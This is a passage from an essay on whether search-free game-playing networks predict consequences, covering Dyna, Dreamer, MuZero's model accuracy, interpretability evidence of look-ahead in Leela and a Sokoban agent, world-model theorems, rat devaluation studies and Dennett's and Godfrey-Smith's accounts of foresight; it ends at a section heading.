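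Dyna also stores what followed each step. Between walks it picks stored steps and applies the same update again, as if it had just taken them. Replaying the step from cell 2 gives that cell a value of 0.9, and replaying the step from cell 1 then gives 0.81, so one walk is enough for both cells to get their values. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) describes Dyna as treating the model's synthetic data as real data and feeding it to a model-free learning rule.

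Dyna plans in the background by any of the definitions above, but its model of the corridor contains only three remembered events. A learner that stored these events and replayed them would reach the same values, and few people would call that foresight. To predict beyond memory, a model must generalise, so that it can return the result of an action the agent never took in that state.

Dreamer, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2019, has a model of that kind. Its training has three parts that run alongside each other:

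1. The agent acts in the real task and stores what it observes.
2. A world model learns from the stored sequences. It compresses each observation into a hidden state and learns to predict the next hidden state and the reward from the current state and action.
3. Starting from hidden states that the agent really reached, the world model imagines what follows, with the policy choosing each action. The policy and a value network learn only from these imagined sequences.

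When Dreamer acts, it runs part of its world model but doesn't imagine any future. The encoder compresses the latest observation, a recurrent network updates the agent's memory using the previous hidden state and the action just taken, and the policy picks an action from the result. The parts that predict rewards and reconstruct observations aren't used. The recurrent network also helped produce the imagined sequences during training, but here it only keeps track of the present, because it takes one step for an action already taken and the new observation corrects it.

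Dreamer is the best example of displaced foresight outside board games. Its policy trains in a learned model that fits LeCun's definition of a world model, so it learns from simulated consequences rather than real ones. Its only limits as support for the rejoinder are that the states are Dreamer's own compressed ones and that the predictions are only as good as the model.

Imagined consequences can mislead an agent. Zhao finds that most agents that set their own targets with a generative model blindly trust those targets, even impossible ones, and that adding a learned feasibility check significantly improves several kinds of planner. He and colleagues mention another remedy from earlier work, running the model backwards. A forward model can give a real state a false value by predicting a future that wouldn't follow. A backward model generates states that might have led to a real one, so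 its mistakes affect the values of states that don't exist and may do less damage.

### How far MuZero's model can be trusted

He and colleagues tested the model that MuZero learns and uses for search. They trained agents to balance a pole on a cart, land a simulated spacecraft and play the video game Breakout. For a given state and sequence of actions, they compared the total reward that the model predicted with the total that the real task would give.

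For very short sequences chosen by MuZero's own policy, the error was close to zero, but it grew steadily with length and was already substantial within the 5 or 10 steps that the training covers. The model was therefore imprecise even about the behaviour that had produced its training data. Next, He and colleagues ranked every possible sequence of 8 actions in the pole task, and of 4 actions in the other two, by how likely MuZero was to choose it. In all three tasks, the error was larger for less likely sequences.

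They also used models saved at different points in training to evaluate the agent's policies from other points. Each model was most accurate about the policy from its own point in training. In the pole and landing tasks, early models were badly wrong about later, better policies. If a model doesn't assign a higher value to a better policy, searching deeper in it won't find that policy. The effect was weaker in Breakout, possibly because five steps are too few for the policies to earn different rewards.

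He and colleagues then let the agents plan. They replaced the value network's estimates with random continuations inside the model to isolate the model's contribution. They compared two searches, one guided by MuZero's policy network and one that gave every action an equal chance.

| Task | Learned model, no guidance | Learned model, guided by the policy network |
|---|---|---|
| Pole | works to a degree, far below a search with the true model | better than the policy network alone |
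| Landing | fails completely | better than the policy network alone |
| Breakout | fails completely | no better than the policy network alone |

Where guidance helped, the gain was small compared with what the same search achieved with the true rules of the task. He and colleagues think that the policy network reduces the number of simulations needed, as in AlphaZero, and also keeps the search among actions for which the model is fairly accurate. This agrees with Hamrick and colleagues' finding that MuZero's choices got much worse when its search tried every action equally.

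These were small tasks without randomness, and He and colleagues caution that their conclusions may not carry over to systems that learn their models differently. They suspect that a model like Dreamer's, which also learns to reconstruct observations, might generalise better when data are scarce, but they didn't test one. In their experiments, MuZero played substantially better throughout training with its full search, including the value network, than with its policy network, though the benefit may come largely from the value network.

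The results do undermine the idea that during training the system explores distant consequences and stores them. MuZero's model was reliable only for the next few steps, and only when the actions were roughly those the agent would have taken anyway. He and colleagues speculate that the model helps mainly by giving MuZero a better internal representation of values and policies than simpler methods have. If they are right, some of what MuZero gains from learning to predict is a by-product of training on a hard task rather than foresight moved into training, and the network would keep that gain even if nobody ever searched with the model.

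## Whether trained networks look ahead on their own

The discussion so far has concerned foresight used to train a network. If a search-free network also works out future positions during its forward pass, it is predicting, so it is poor evidence for competence without prediction. The rejoinder would also need amending, because training would have both drawn on foresight and rebuilt it inside the network.

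Playing strength can't show whether a network looks ahead. A network that finds the queen sacrifice from the first section may have worked out the mate, or it may have learned that a rook on the back rank is a good target when pawns shut in the king. Researchers have therefore examined activations, the numbers a network computes between input and output.

### A later move inside a chess network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines a Leela network that learned from an earlier network's tree searches. The network is a transformer with 15 layers, 109 million weights and a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares. Researchers can therefore check what information it stores for a given square, such as h4, after each layer.

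Jenner and colleagues wanted positions where looking ahead was likely to matter, so they started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles. Each has one winning move and a recorded best line of at least three half-moves: the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's follow-up. They kept only puzzles in which Leela gave each of the player's moves at least 50% probability and a tiny network with 390,000 weights gave each no more than 10%. The opponent's reply also had to be easy for the tiny network to predict, so that there was a single line to look for. About 22,500 puzzles (2.5%) remained. The results therefore describe hard tactical positions, and Jenner and colleagues don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position.

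In their main example, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White mates by moving a rook to h4. If Leela looks ahead, it should contain information about the rook move while it is still choosing the knight move. Jenner and colleagues guessed that this information would be on h4, where the rook will land, and tested this with activation patching.

1. They make a small change to the position, such as adding a pawn or moving a piece. The change has to make Leela's probability for the winning move collapse while barely affecting the tiny network.
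2. They run Leela on the original position and on the altered one, and save the activations.
3. They run Leela on the original again, but after one layer they overwrite the activations on one square with those from the altered position.
4. They measure how far the probability of the winning move falls. A large fall means that the square held information on which Leela's choice depended.

Overwriting the follow-up move's landing square in layer 10 reduced the log odds of the winning move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. Two other squares had large effects for less interesting reasons. The altered square was the only difference in the input, and the network computes the winning move's probability from that move's landing square. Overwriting the most influential of the remaining 61 squares in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which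 would take 50% down to 37%.

Jenner and colleagues then looked for how this information reaches the decision. In a transformer, attention heads copy information between positions, which in Leela are squares, and each head gives every pair of squares a weight. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest of the 4,096 weights in one of Leela's 360 heads linked the follow-up move's landing square to the landing square of the move about to be played, so the head carried information from a later move back to the present one. Setting that weight to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, which would turn a probability of 50% into 18%. Setting the other 4,095 to zero together had a much smaller effect.

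Other heads follow how pieces move. Jenner and colleagues found 22 whose weights connect squares a knight's move apart, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the follow-up is a rook move to h4, blocking the rook heads from reading h4 should hide what a rook would do there. They tried this on puzzles with lines longer than three half-moves, using the heads that matched the piece. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces, or a random square, had little effect. This is the most direct sign that the network works out consequences, because the piece has not yet reached the square.

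They also trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a particular fact from a network's activations. Given the landing square t of the move that Leela prefers, it gives every square y the score

(U h_y) · (V h_t) + c,

where h_y and h_t are the activations on the two squares, and U, V and c are learned. The square with the highest score is the probe's guess at where the follow-up move will land. After layer 12, the guess was right in 92% of the puzzles that the team had held back for testing. A probe trained on a copy of Leela with random weights was right in only 15%, so the probe could not have been solving the puzzles by itself.

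Overwriting the landing square of the opponent's reply, however, had no comparable effect. This is a problem for a claim about look-ahead, since the reply is the one move in the line that the player doesn't choose. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in their puzzles may be too obvious to matter. The effects were also weaker in the 17% of puzzles where the reply lands on a different square from the player's first move. In those puzzles, the head that carries information back seemed to have a different function.

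The experiments covered one line of play per puzzle and did not test whether Leela compares several lines, which Jenner and colleagues would call search. In a forum post with the same title as the paper, Jenner strongly suspects that it sometimes compares several. But a network could in principle examine a single promising line and fall back on a safe-looking move if the line turned out badly. He also doubts that Leela contains a general search that someone could use for a different goal, since whatever it does is probably specific to chess.

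DeepMind's search-free transformer, which learned from Stockfish's evaluations, is similar in design to this version of Leela and was about as strong. Jenner and colleagues think it may have learned to look ahead as well, but they didn't examine it.

### Longer lines and alternative moves

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) studied the question of several lines in the same network, sorting the puzzles by where the moves land. In a type 112 puzzle, the player's move and the reply land on one square and the follow-up lands on another, as in the knight sacrifice on g6. The queen sacrifice from the first section is type 111 because all three moves land on d8.

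The network processes these types differently. The head that carries information back matters most in type 112, while two other heads matter more in type 111. The head that carries information back also matters more when the line ends in checkmate, and in longer lines without a checkmate another head partly takes its place. So the network does not use the same look-ahead mechanism in every position.

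Cruz then extended the tests to the fifth and seventh half-moves, which are the player's third and fourth moves in the line. Overwriting the fifth half-move's landing square lowered the odds of the winning move in most types of puzzle, strongly in some and hardly at all in others. For the seventh, the probe's accuracy was low but better than on a random network. Cruz writes that Leela processes information "up to seven moves ahead", but these are half-moves and include the one Leela is about to play, so the network represents at most three later moves by the same player.

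The same arrangement of squares had similar effects whether it occurred at the start of a line or later in it. This suggests that the network has learned rules it can reuse at different distances, rather than only memorising positions.

To study alternative lines, Cruz selected 609 puzzles with two good first moves, each of which Leela chose about half the time. As expected, overwriting the landing square of one line's first move made Leela more likely to play the other line. Overwriting the landing square of one line's follow-up move often had the same effect. So information about where one line leads influences whether Leela chooses another, which is the evidence of comparison that the earlier study lacked.

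It is still some way from a tree search. Both moves in these puzzles were good, so the experiment couldn't show whether the network would reject a tempting move because of a reply several half-moves later. Cruz also acknowledges that the results can't establish whether the network is planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

### Calculation or patterns

A commenter on Jenner's post had already argued that learned patterns could explain such results. A network might learn that a knight move to g6 is often strong when the enemy king is on h8, a queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook is ready to reach the h-file. Because this pattern includes the square where the rook will land, overwriting that square would break the pattern, and a probe could read the rook's destination from it, even if the network never worked through the moves in order.

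The difference should show up in unfamiliar positions. A procedure for calculating works on any position, so it needs relatively little training data, while a store of patterns needs many examples of each pattern. A critic who had raised this objection in the discussion tried to test it on 1,895 composed chess problems, which look unlike positions from ordinary games and have only one winning first move. Leela's network found that move in slightly more than half.

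The same network also estimates the chance of winning, so the critic checked whether this estimate reflected the wins it found. The estimate averaged about 40% on the problems the network solved, however long the mate was, and about 30% on those it failed. The network also solved long mates more often than short ones, whereas people who calculate solve short ones more often. Its estimates fell to almost zero when White was far behind in material. The critic concluded that deliberate calculation can't account for much of Leela's skill at puzzles, but conceded that the results also fit a mixture of patterns and occasional look-ahead.

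A co-author of the study replied that these problems may be so hard that the network often picks the right move partly by luck, because the move looks natural. The original study had tried to exclude such cases by discarding puzzles that the tiny network could solve. Jenner and colleagues had also found that overwriting the square where the follow-up move lands lowers Leela's estimated chance of winning, so in their puzzles the estimate depends on information about later moves.

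The author agreed, though, that look-ahead may account for only a small part of Leela's strength, and expected most of the weights to store knowledge and patterns. Jenner and colleagues measured how blocking the look-ahead mechanism affects puzzle solutions, but not how it affects Leela's results over whole games. Leela is still fairly good evidence that a player can do well without working through future moves if it would keep most of its strength with the mechanism blocked, but it is no evidence of this if it would lose most of that strength.

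### A Sokoban player trained without a model

Leela learned from a search program, so any look-ahead inside it might be an imitation of its teacher. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that learned Sokoban without such a teacher, through model-free learning over 250 million moves. In Sokoban, a player walks around an 8×8 grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

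The network runs its three layers three times before each action, updating a memory laid out like the grid. Earlier work found that networks of this design play Sokoban better than MuZero and solve more puzzles when they get extra time before moving. This behaviour resembles planning, but clever rules of thumb might also produce it.

Bush and colleagues note that "planning" has many meanings in reinforcement learning, including the use of a model during training (background planning). They count an agent as planning only if, when it makes a decision, it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result. This excludes background planning, so AlphaZero's network, when it plays without its search, wouldn't count as planning just because a search had trained it.

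For each square, the researchers looked in the network's memory for the direction from which the player will next step onto it, if the player ever does, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Both depend on what happens later in the episode, so the researchers can label a square only after the network has finished playing. They trained probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on another 1,000. The simplest probes used only the 32 numbers stored at the square, and they predicted both directions much better than probes that saw only the current board.

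These predictions, drawn as arrows on the grid, usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often for several boxes at once. In some examples the arrows first follow an obvious route that is blocked, then switch to a longer one. When the team made the player stand still for five steps, the probes' predictions of its later behaviour kept improving, as one would expect if the network was still refining its route. During training, the ability to solve more puzzles with extra time appeared at about the same stage as the representations that the probes read.

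Bush and colleagues then changed the plan directly. They built levels with a short route and a long one, either for the player or for a box. The unaltered network takes the short route. They used the probes to find which activations represent each direction, then added the activations for "never" to the squares on the short route and those for the correct direction to the start of the long one. They did this in one layer at a time and counted how often the network solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with random additions of similar size.

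| Layer changed | Player takes long route | With random additions | Box takes long route | With random additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The effect of the random additions varied widely between sets, but the real ones did far better in every comparison. The network's later behaviour therefore depends on these representations, which are not just a by-product that a probe can read. The evidence is weakest for the claim that the network judges a route by its consequences, because it consists mainly of examples in which the network replaces a bad route with a better one.

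This result weakens both sides a little. Although the player's training was model-free, the sceptics' opponents can't use it as an example of competence without prediction, because the network developed foresight through practice and used it while playing. The rejoinder doesn't describe this player either, because its foresight didn't come from search or a learned model.

It is unclear how often networks learn to look ahead on their own. Sokoban strongly rewards looking ahead, and the network's grid-shaped memory and repeated computation suit the task. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a more ordinary type of network playing Sokoban, and in their original design playing a small version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether ordinary networks would learn to plan in ordinary tasks. None of these studies examined the Stratego networks, which are the best players that use no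 search in either training or play.

### What a general agent must contain

Looking inside one network at a time can't show whether every capable agent predicts. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, tried to prove something of the kind mathematically, using an agent's choices instead of its activations. They make these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes. The agent can get from any state to any other.
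- The agent sees the whole state and doesn't choose at random.
- The agent accepts goals. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth n is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence.
- For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Let P be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. Richens and colleagues prove that an outsider can estimate P from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

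√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P is 0.7 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.22 for goals of depth 11 and 0.07 for goals of depth 101. An agent that succeeds at longer goals therefore must reflect its environment more accurately.

In the proof, an observer estimates a probability from the bets an agent chooses, without looking inside the agent. Suppose that a robot's push moves a heavy box 70% of the time. The observer gives the robot a goal that it can meet in two ways. It can press a red button and then move the box at most six times in ten pushes, or press a blue button and then move it more than six times. The chance of more than six is 65%, so a perfect robot presses blue. If the observer raises the threshold to seven, the chance of at most seven is 62%, so the robot presses red. The switch shows that the median is seven successes in ten, which gives an estimate of 0.7. More pushes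 would give a finer estimate.

In a random environment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered a fairly accurate model, even though their agent broke the assumptions by failing completely at some goals. The average error fell with depth at about the rate in the formula. They also proved that nothing can be recovered from an agent whose goals concern only the next step, because such an agent can act optimally without its choices revealing the probabilities.

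Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free route to general agents. But their proof concerns the information in the agent's choices, and they say explicitly that it doesn't show that the agent uses a model to plan. A vast table listing the best action for every goal and history would also satisfy the theorem, yet looking up an entry would involve no prediction. Another version of the paper is titled *General agents need world models*, but "contain" is a safer verb than "need".

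The theorem doesn't cover the chess networks either. They have one goal, so an observer can't set them other tasks and watch what they choose. Chess also violates the assumption that every state can be reached from every other, because captures and pawn moves can't be undone. Sokoban violates it for a similar reason. The theorem is more relevant to the sceptics' wider claim about systems that pursue many goals over long periods. If such a system succeeds, its behaviour must contain detailed information about how its environment works, whether or not anyone built a world model into it. Rare events are an exception, because the error in an estimated probability can be larger than the probability itself.

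Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, relaxed some of the theorem's assumptions. The result still holds for agents that choose at random, as long as δ is below one half. The limit is one half because, in the example with the buttons, a robot that picks a button by tossing a coin succeeds half the time, which is always at least half the best possible chance, yet its choices give no information about the box. Cifuentes also showed that the agent needs to be good only at goals with two alternatives, a much smaller set than in the original theorem.

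The theorem extends to agents that can't see the whole state. Oddly, it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals still refer to the real states. The best policy can choose its first action and then move at random until the required situations have come up often enough. It only has to judge at the start which alternative is more likely. If the goals refer to what the agent observes, an agent can be optimal without its choices revealing how the states change. In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav instead handle partial observation by assuming that the environment can return to its starting conditions, so that an observer can repeat the tests. The model they recover predicts the agent's observations.

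Cifuentes adds that the agents in these proofs have unlimited time. Wandering at random is a good way to reach a goal only if delay doesn't matter, and the extended theorem might be false if agents were penalized for slowness.

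## What it takes to count as predicting consequences

Two people can agree about how a network learned and what its activations contain, and still disagree about whether it predicts consequences. Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans only if it forms and evaluates sequences of actions while it is deciding. Alver and Precup's definition lets the same work happen long before. Much of the disagreement comes from people using different criteria, and four of them matter here:

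- (a) The system represents the outcomes of its options when it chooses.
- (b) Its choice changes at once when an outcome's worth changes.
- (c) Some process in its causal history computed the outcomes of options.
- (d) Outcomes that really occurred selected it.

LeCun defines a world model as something that takes a state and an imagined action and predicts the next state. This definition commits the sceptics to something like (a). The rejoinder shows at most that search-free networks satisfy (c), so it helps the sceptics only if (c) is a fair reading of what they meant by prediction.

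### A number or an outcome

Criterion (a) is the closest to ordinary usage. People say a chess player foresaw a mate if she had it in mind when she chose her move, but not if only her coach had worked it out the year before. The criterion also fits the sceptics' reason for caring about prediction. A system that can work out what an untried action would do can get around an obstacle it has never met.

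It is hard to decide what counts as representing an outcome. DeepMind's transformer, which was trained to copy Stockfish's evaluations, estimates the chance of winning for each legal move, so it has a forecast for every option. But a move that wins a pawn and a move that starts an attack on the king can both get 62%, and the number doesn't distinguish their outcomes.

In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) propose that one system in the brain chooses actions by searching a tree, linking predictions about the immediate result of each action in a sequence. A second system stores a single number for the long-run value of each action in each situation. They argue that only the tree search lists the specific consequences the animal expects, such as which food it will get. By this standard, a network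 that outputs only values satisfies (a) in a weak sense, unless it also works out later moves internally, as Leela's network seems to do in hard puzzles.

### Rats that came to dislike their reward

A stored value and a search usually lead to the same action, so we can't tell from ordinary behaviour which one an animal is using. Psychologists tell them apart by changing what an outcome is worth to the animal after it has learned how to get it. Adams and Dickinson (1981) did this with hungry rats in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*.

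1. The rats learned to press a lever for one type of food. They also received a second type, which came whether or not they pressed. In one experiment the two foods came on separate days, and in the other they alternated within each session.
2. The researchers then gave the rats a food aversion, which experimenters usually do by making an animal ill after it eats. One group became averse to the food it had worked for. The control group became averse to the free food.
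3. The rats could press the lever again, but no food came.

In both experiments, the rats that now disliked the food they had worked for pressed less than the controls. Later tests confirmed that the controls had developed an about equally strong aversion to a food, so illness or a general loss of appetite can't explain the difference. The remaining explanation is that the rats' pressing depended on which food it led to.

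The third step leaves out the food because otherwise a rat with no idea what pressing leads to could press, taste the food and learn to stop. Without food, both groups gradually stop pressing, so only the extra drop in the first group counts as evidence.

Daw and Niv's theory explains this result with the equation that game programs use,

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) max Q(s′, a′),

where T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, the sum runs over the possible next states, and the maximum is over the actions available there. The value of a final state is the worth of the reward in it. Suppose that pressing the lever drops a pellet into a tray 90% of the time, and that a pellet is worth 1 to a hungry rat. Both systems value pressing at 0.9. After the illness a pellet is worth 0. A rat that searches the tree multiplies 0.9 by 0 and has no reason to press, but a rat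 that relies on the cache still has 0.9 stored for the lever.

To lower the cached value, the rat would have to eat a pellet from the tray and then press the lever again. Eating the pellet reduces the stored value of going to the tray, and pressing the lever passes that reduction back one step. Daw and colleagues add that both systems can learn from tasting the food that it is now worse. Only the tree search uses that knowledge to update the value of an earlier action that the animal hasn't repeated.

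Animals don't always behave as if they were searching. In the experiments that Daw and Niv's team reviewed, moderately trained rats pressed less after the food lost its value, but extensively trained rats kept pressing as before, which psychologists call habitual behaviour. Extensively trained rats stayed sensitive to the food's value when they had two actions for two different foods. Reaching into the food tray, the last step before eating, also remained sensitive, though the evidence for this is weaker. Damage to the dopamine supply of one brain area, the dorsolateral striatum, kept overtrained rats sensitive. Damage to parts of the prefrontal cortex made even moderately trained rats insensitive.

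Daw and colleagues explain the pattern by proposing that the brain relies on whichever system's estimates are more certain. Tree search makes better use of scarce experience, because each new observation affects the values of all the actions that lead to it, but every step adds some error. The cache learns slowly and then recalls its values without further calculation. After long practice on a simple task, the cache's estimates become more certain than those of tree search. In simulations averaged over 250 runs, this rule reproduced the effects of training and of closeness to the reward.

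A rat's habitual lever-pressing may not be displaced foresight, even though the rat once pressed with the food in mind and now presses without thinking of it. In the theory, the two systems learn separately, and the cache gets its values from rewards the rat actually received. The habit satisfies (d), but the earlier planning need not have contributed to it. A later human study, *Model-Based Influences on Humans' Choices and Striatal Prediction Errors*, complicates this separation. Daw, Dolan and colleagues found that people's choices reflected both kinds of learning, and so did a brain signal that researchers had expected to track only the cached kind.

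Criterion (b) has the advantage of needing no access to a system's internals. It also picks out a practically important ability. Kool et al. (2018) note that a planner can change its policy to suit a goal without relearning its whole model, though it needs more time and computation than a system that looks up stored values. In *Kinds of Minds* (1996), the philosopher Daniel Dennett recalls older experiments in which an outcome gained value instead of losing it. Rats explored a maze that contained no reward. When experimenters later added something rats valued, the rats that had explored the maze found it much more easily than rats that were new to it.

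For some actions, an animal's behaviour changes "at once" only after it has tried the food under the new conditions and learned what the food is now worth. A rat that has never eaten a certain food while full, for example, may keep working for it when full.

### If stalemate became a win tonight

In chess, stalemate occurs when the player to move has no legal move and isn't in check, and the game is drawn. Suppose that starting tonight, a player who stalemates the opponent wins instead.

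White has a king on g6, a bishop on e4 and a pawn on h6. Black has only a king, on h8. Under the old rule White can't win, because the bishop moves on light squares and can never attack the dark corner. Moving the bishop to d5 or the pawn to h7 takes away g8, the king's last free square, and leaves Black in stalemate. Both moves drew the game yesterday, but they win it now that stalemate counts as a win.

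If programmers change a searching program's score for stalemate from 0 to 1, then at its next move the search generates the position after the bishop goes to d5, finds that Black has no legal reply, and returns 1. A search-free network that has not been retrained or given the new rule has the same weights and input as before, so it plays as it did before. It might happen to move the bishop to d5, but not because of the new rule.

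The searching program adapts only as far as its search reaches. AlphaZero's search stops at positions that the network evaluates, and the network still scores endings like this one as draws. If stalemate is thirty moves away, the program may not detect that the position is now winning. Daw and colleagues describe the same mixture in brains, where a planner can search part of the way and use cached values for the rest. A program that looks only one move ahead could still pass the test here if it scores finished games by the rules. That includes versions that their developers describe as playing without search.

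If Leela's network does represent future moves, it might contain the information that Black will have no move after the bishop reaches d5 and still treat the result as a draw, because its estimates of what positions are worth are also fixed in its weights. It would then satisfy (a) but fail (b). A human grandmaster who hasn't heard about the new rule would play in much the same way, and nobody would conclude that she can't foresee a stalemate. But telling her the rule would be enough to change her play, while the network's input has no way to include it. Criterion (b) therefore tests whether a system that knows what will happen can separately revise its estimate of what that outcome is worth.

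This also makes the comparison a little unfair to the network, because the rats learned about the change by eating the food and falling ill. A closer equivalent would be to train the network only on stalemated positions, now scored as wins, and see whether it starts to choose moves that lead to them. This test would need a control like the one for the rats, because training changes weights that the network uses for many positions, and its moves might shift for reasons unrelated to where they lead. None of the chess studies discussed so far tried this.

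A network that ignored the new rule would fail the test but could still beat most opponents. A player who can force checkmate under the old rule can still force it, because a forced win already allows the opponent no stalemate. Lost positions stay lost for the same reason. The new rule can change the result only of positions that used to be drawn, so a perfect player of the old game would go wrong only by choosing the wrong move among several drawing ones. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), which includes games that AlphaZero played against itself with stalemate as a win, describes them as at first glance almost indistinguishable from classical chess.

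For the same reason, good play under a changed rule doesn't prove foresight. *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering* (2022) took networks trained on standard Atari games and tested them on altered versions without further training. The networks chose actions from learned values, with no search. A surprising amount of their skill carried over, and in a timed version of Breakout they did better than networks trained on that version with the same amount of data and computation. In many other variants, they needed further training to catch up. A fair test has to remove search and use a change that makes the old behaviour wrong. *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants* (2021) moved networks between variants of nine games, but both players in its matches used tree search, so the results don't show what the networks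 could do alone.

### Skill from outcomes that nobody computed

Criterion (c) is about a system's history instead of its present abilities. The best argument for it is that the history explains the system's competence and helps predict where the system will fail. An engine copy inherits its engine's misjudgements, and a driving policy inherits a simulator's incorrect model of a red light. The skill wouldn't exist without the earlier computation, which is a good reason to mention that computation when someone presents the skill as free of foresight.

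As a definition of prediction, however, (c) is too broad. The designer of the mousetrap worked out that a mouse taking the bait would release the spring, so by (c) the trap predicts consequences, although it would snap in the same way if a pencil touched it. A defender of (c) can reply that the foresight belongs to the designer, as Block said of the machine that looked up its conversation, but that gives up the claim that the system itself predicts.

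Any process in which real outcomes determine what survives meets criterion (d). *Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away* (Dennett, 1975) gives the argument for taking this criterion seriously. The law of effect is Edward Thorndike's principle that animals repeat successful behaviour and abandon unsuccessful behaviour. Dennett argued that psychology must not explain intelligence by assuming more intelligence, such as an intelligent agent inside the head, and that Darwin's theory of natural selection is the model for explanations that avoid this. If he is right, trial and error is more basic than prediction, because we still have to explain how any accurate predictor became accurate.

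Natural selection is also the hardest test for the idea of displaced foresight. Dennett describes infants who have just learned to crawl and come to a pane of glass over an apparent drop. The glass would hold them, and their mothers call from the other side, but they hang back even though they have never fallen. Their caution works well in most places, and it comes from their ancestors' experience. Nothing in that history computed the result of a fall in advance. Some animals fell, others didn't, and the survivors had more descendants. The reflex therefore satisfies (d) but not (c).

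The same kind of equation can describe both self-play and natural selection. Biologists describe selection with the replicator equation, in which each variant's share of a population changes at a rate equal to that share multiplied by the difference between the variant's growth rate and the population average. DeepNash's learning rule has the same form, apart from a correction against cycling, with moves in place of variants and average game results in place of growth rates.

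Others have drawn the parallel for learning in general. Dennett agrees with the psychologist B. F. Skinner that it matters little where one draws the line between shaping by natural selection and later shaping by experience. *What Darwin Got Wrong* goes further, calling natural selection and Skinner's theory of learning virtually identical. The book argues that this counts against Darwin because Skinner's theory is discredited, but one can accept the similarity without rejecting Darwin's theory.

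If selection by outcomes counts as foresight, the rejoinder is true of every search-free network, but it is equally true of a bacterium that swims towards food. The sceptics' claim would then be only that dangerous competence requires a history of selection. Every trained network has something like that history, including the language models the sceptics consider harmless, so the claim could no longer show that any of them is safe.

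If natural selection doesn't count as foresight, defenders have to explain why self-play does. They could point to the value estimate, which has no equivalent in natural selection, but self-play can work without it. Appealing to the simulator doesn't help either, because in a board game it only plays the game. Their best remaining argument is that defeats in self-play cause no loss that matters, and the program learns from them before it meets a real opponent.

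### Trying things in the world and trying them in a model

Dennett built a classification around this advantage. Darwinian creatures have fixed behaviour, and natural selection favours those whose behaviour helps them survive. Skinnerian creatures can also learn, by trying actions and repeating those that bring rewards, which works as long as an early mistake doesn't kill them. Popperian creatures filter out bad actions before trying them. He named them after the philosopher Karl Popper, who said that this "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead".

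Dennett's example of the Popperian method is a flight simulator, in which pilots learn what to do in a crisis without risking an aircraft. This is very close to displaced foresight, because the pilot learns earlier and later acts without the simulator. He says it would be equally Popperian to have pilots read a book explaining every contingency, which resembles training a network on an engine's evaluations. By his account, the Gigaflow driving policy is like a pilot who has finished simulator training. Self-play in Stratego is less like this and more like playing a thousand friendly games before a tournament, where a person tries things in the world at low stakes without modelling anything.

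The account favors the rejoinder partly because Dennett's requirement is easy to meet. He requires only that accurate information about the world gets into the creature, through inheritance or experience, in a form that can weed out bad actions. The infant at the glass, fish, and many invertebrates meet this requirement. Any trained network would too, since its first move against a new opponent is much better than chance.

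Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, objects that this undoes Dennett's own distinction. If a creature needs only some filter based on experience, classical conditioning is enough, as when Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell comes before food. In his view, a Popperian creature has to carry out the test internally, by assessing the consequences of an action it hasn't taken. People can do this. He thinks it isn't completely clear that any other animal can, though some mammals and birds might.

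His treatment of conditioning also shows that an animal can predict events without being sensitive to consequences, and vice versa. An animal that couldn't tell good outcomes from bad could still learn that one event follows another, and so behave appropriately when the first occurs. But this would give it no reason to press a lever, because a press doesn't happen until the animal decides to make one. For an animal to learn from reward, the results of its actions have to change how it behaves later, whether or not it predicts them. A network's estimate of who will win a game is like the first animal's prediction that one event will follow another.

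Godfrey-Smith describes an experiment in which New Caledonian crows showed skill without causal reasoning. Researchers trained the crows on a puzzle box that sometimes gave them food. From this training, an animal that understood cause and effect could have worked out a new action that would also release the food. He compares this to seeing the wind shake fruit from a branch and realising that one could shake the branch oneself. The crows readily repeated whatever had earned them food, but unlike two-year-old children, they didn't find the new action.

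Under Godfrey-Smith's stricter standard, whether a machine predicts consequences depends on which part of the system one examines. While Dreamer trains, its policy proposes actions and its world model predicts their results, so the system as a whole tests options internally, which makes training Popperian. The policy that later acts in the real task runs no such test and may act from habit, like a pilot who responds to an alarm by drill.

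Neither philosopher expects perfectly sharp boundaries. Dennett (2018) wrote that he wanted to preserve gradualism while still marking plateaus, and Godfrey-Smith notes that many researchers now explain even simple conditioning by supposing that animals build small models of what depends on what. MuZero's learned model is reliable for only a few steps, so systems like it may lie between the plateaus.

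### Six systems against the four criteria

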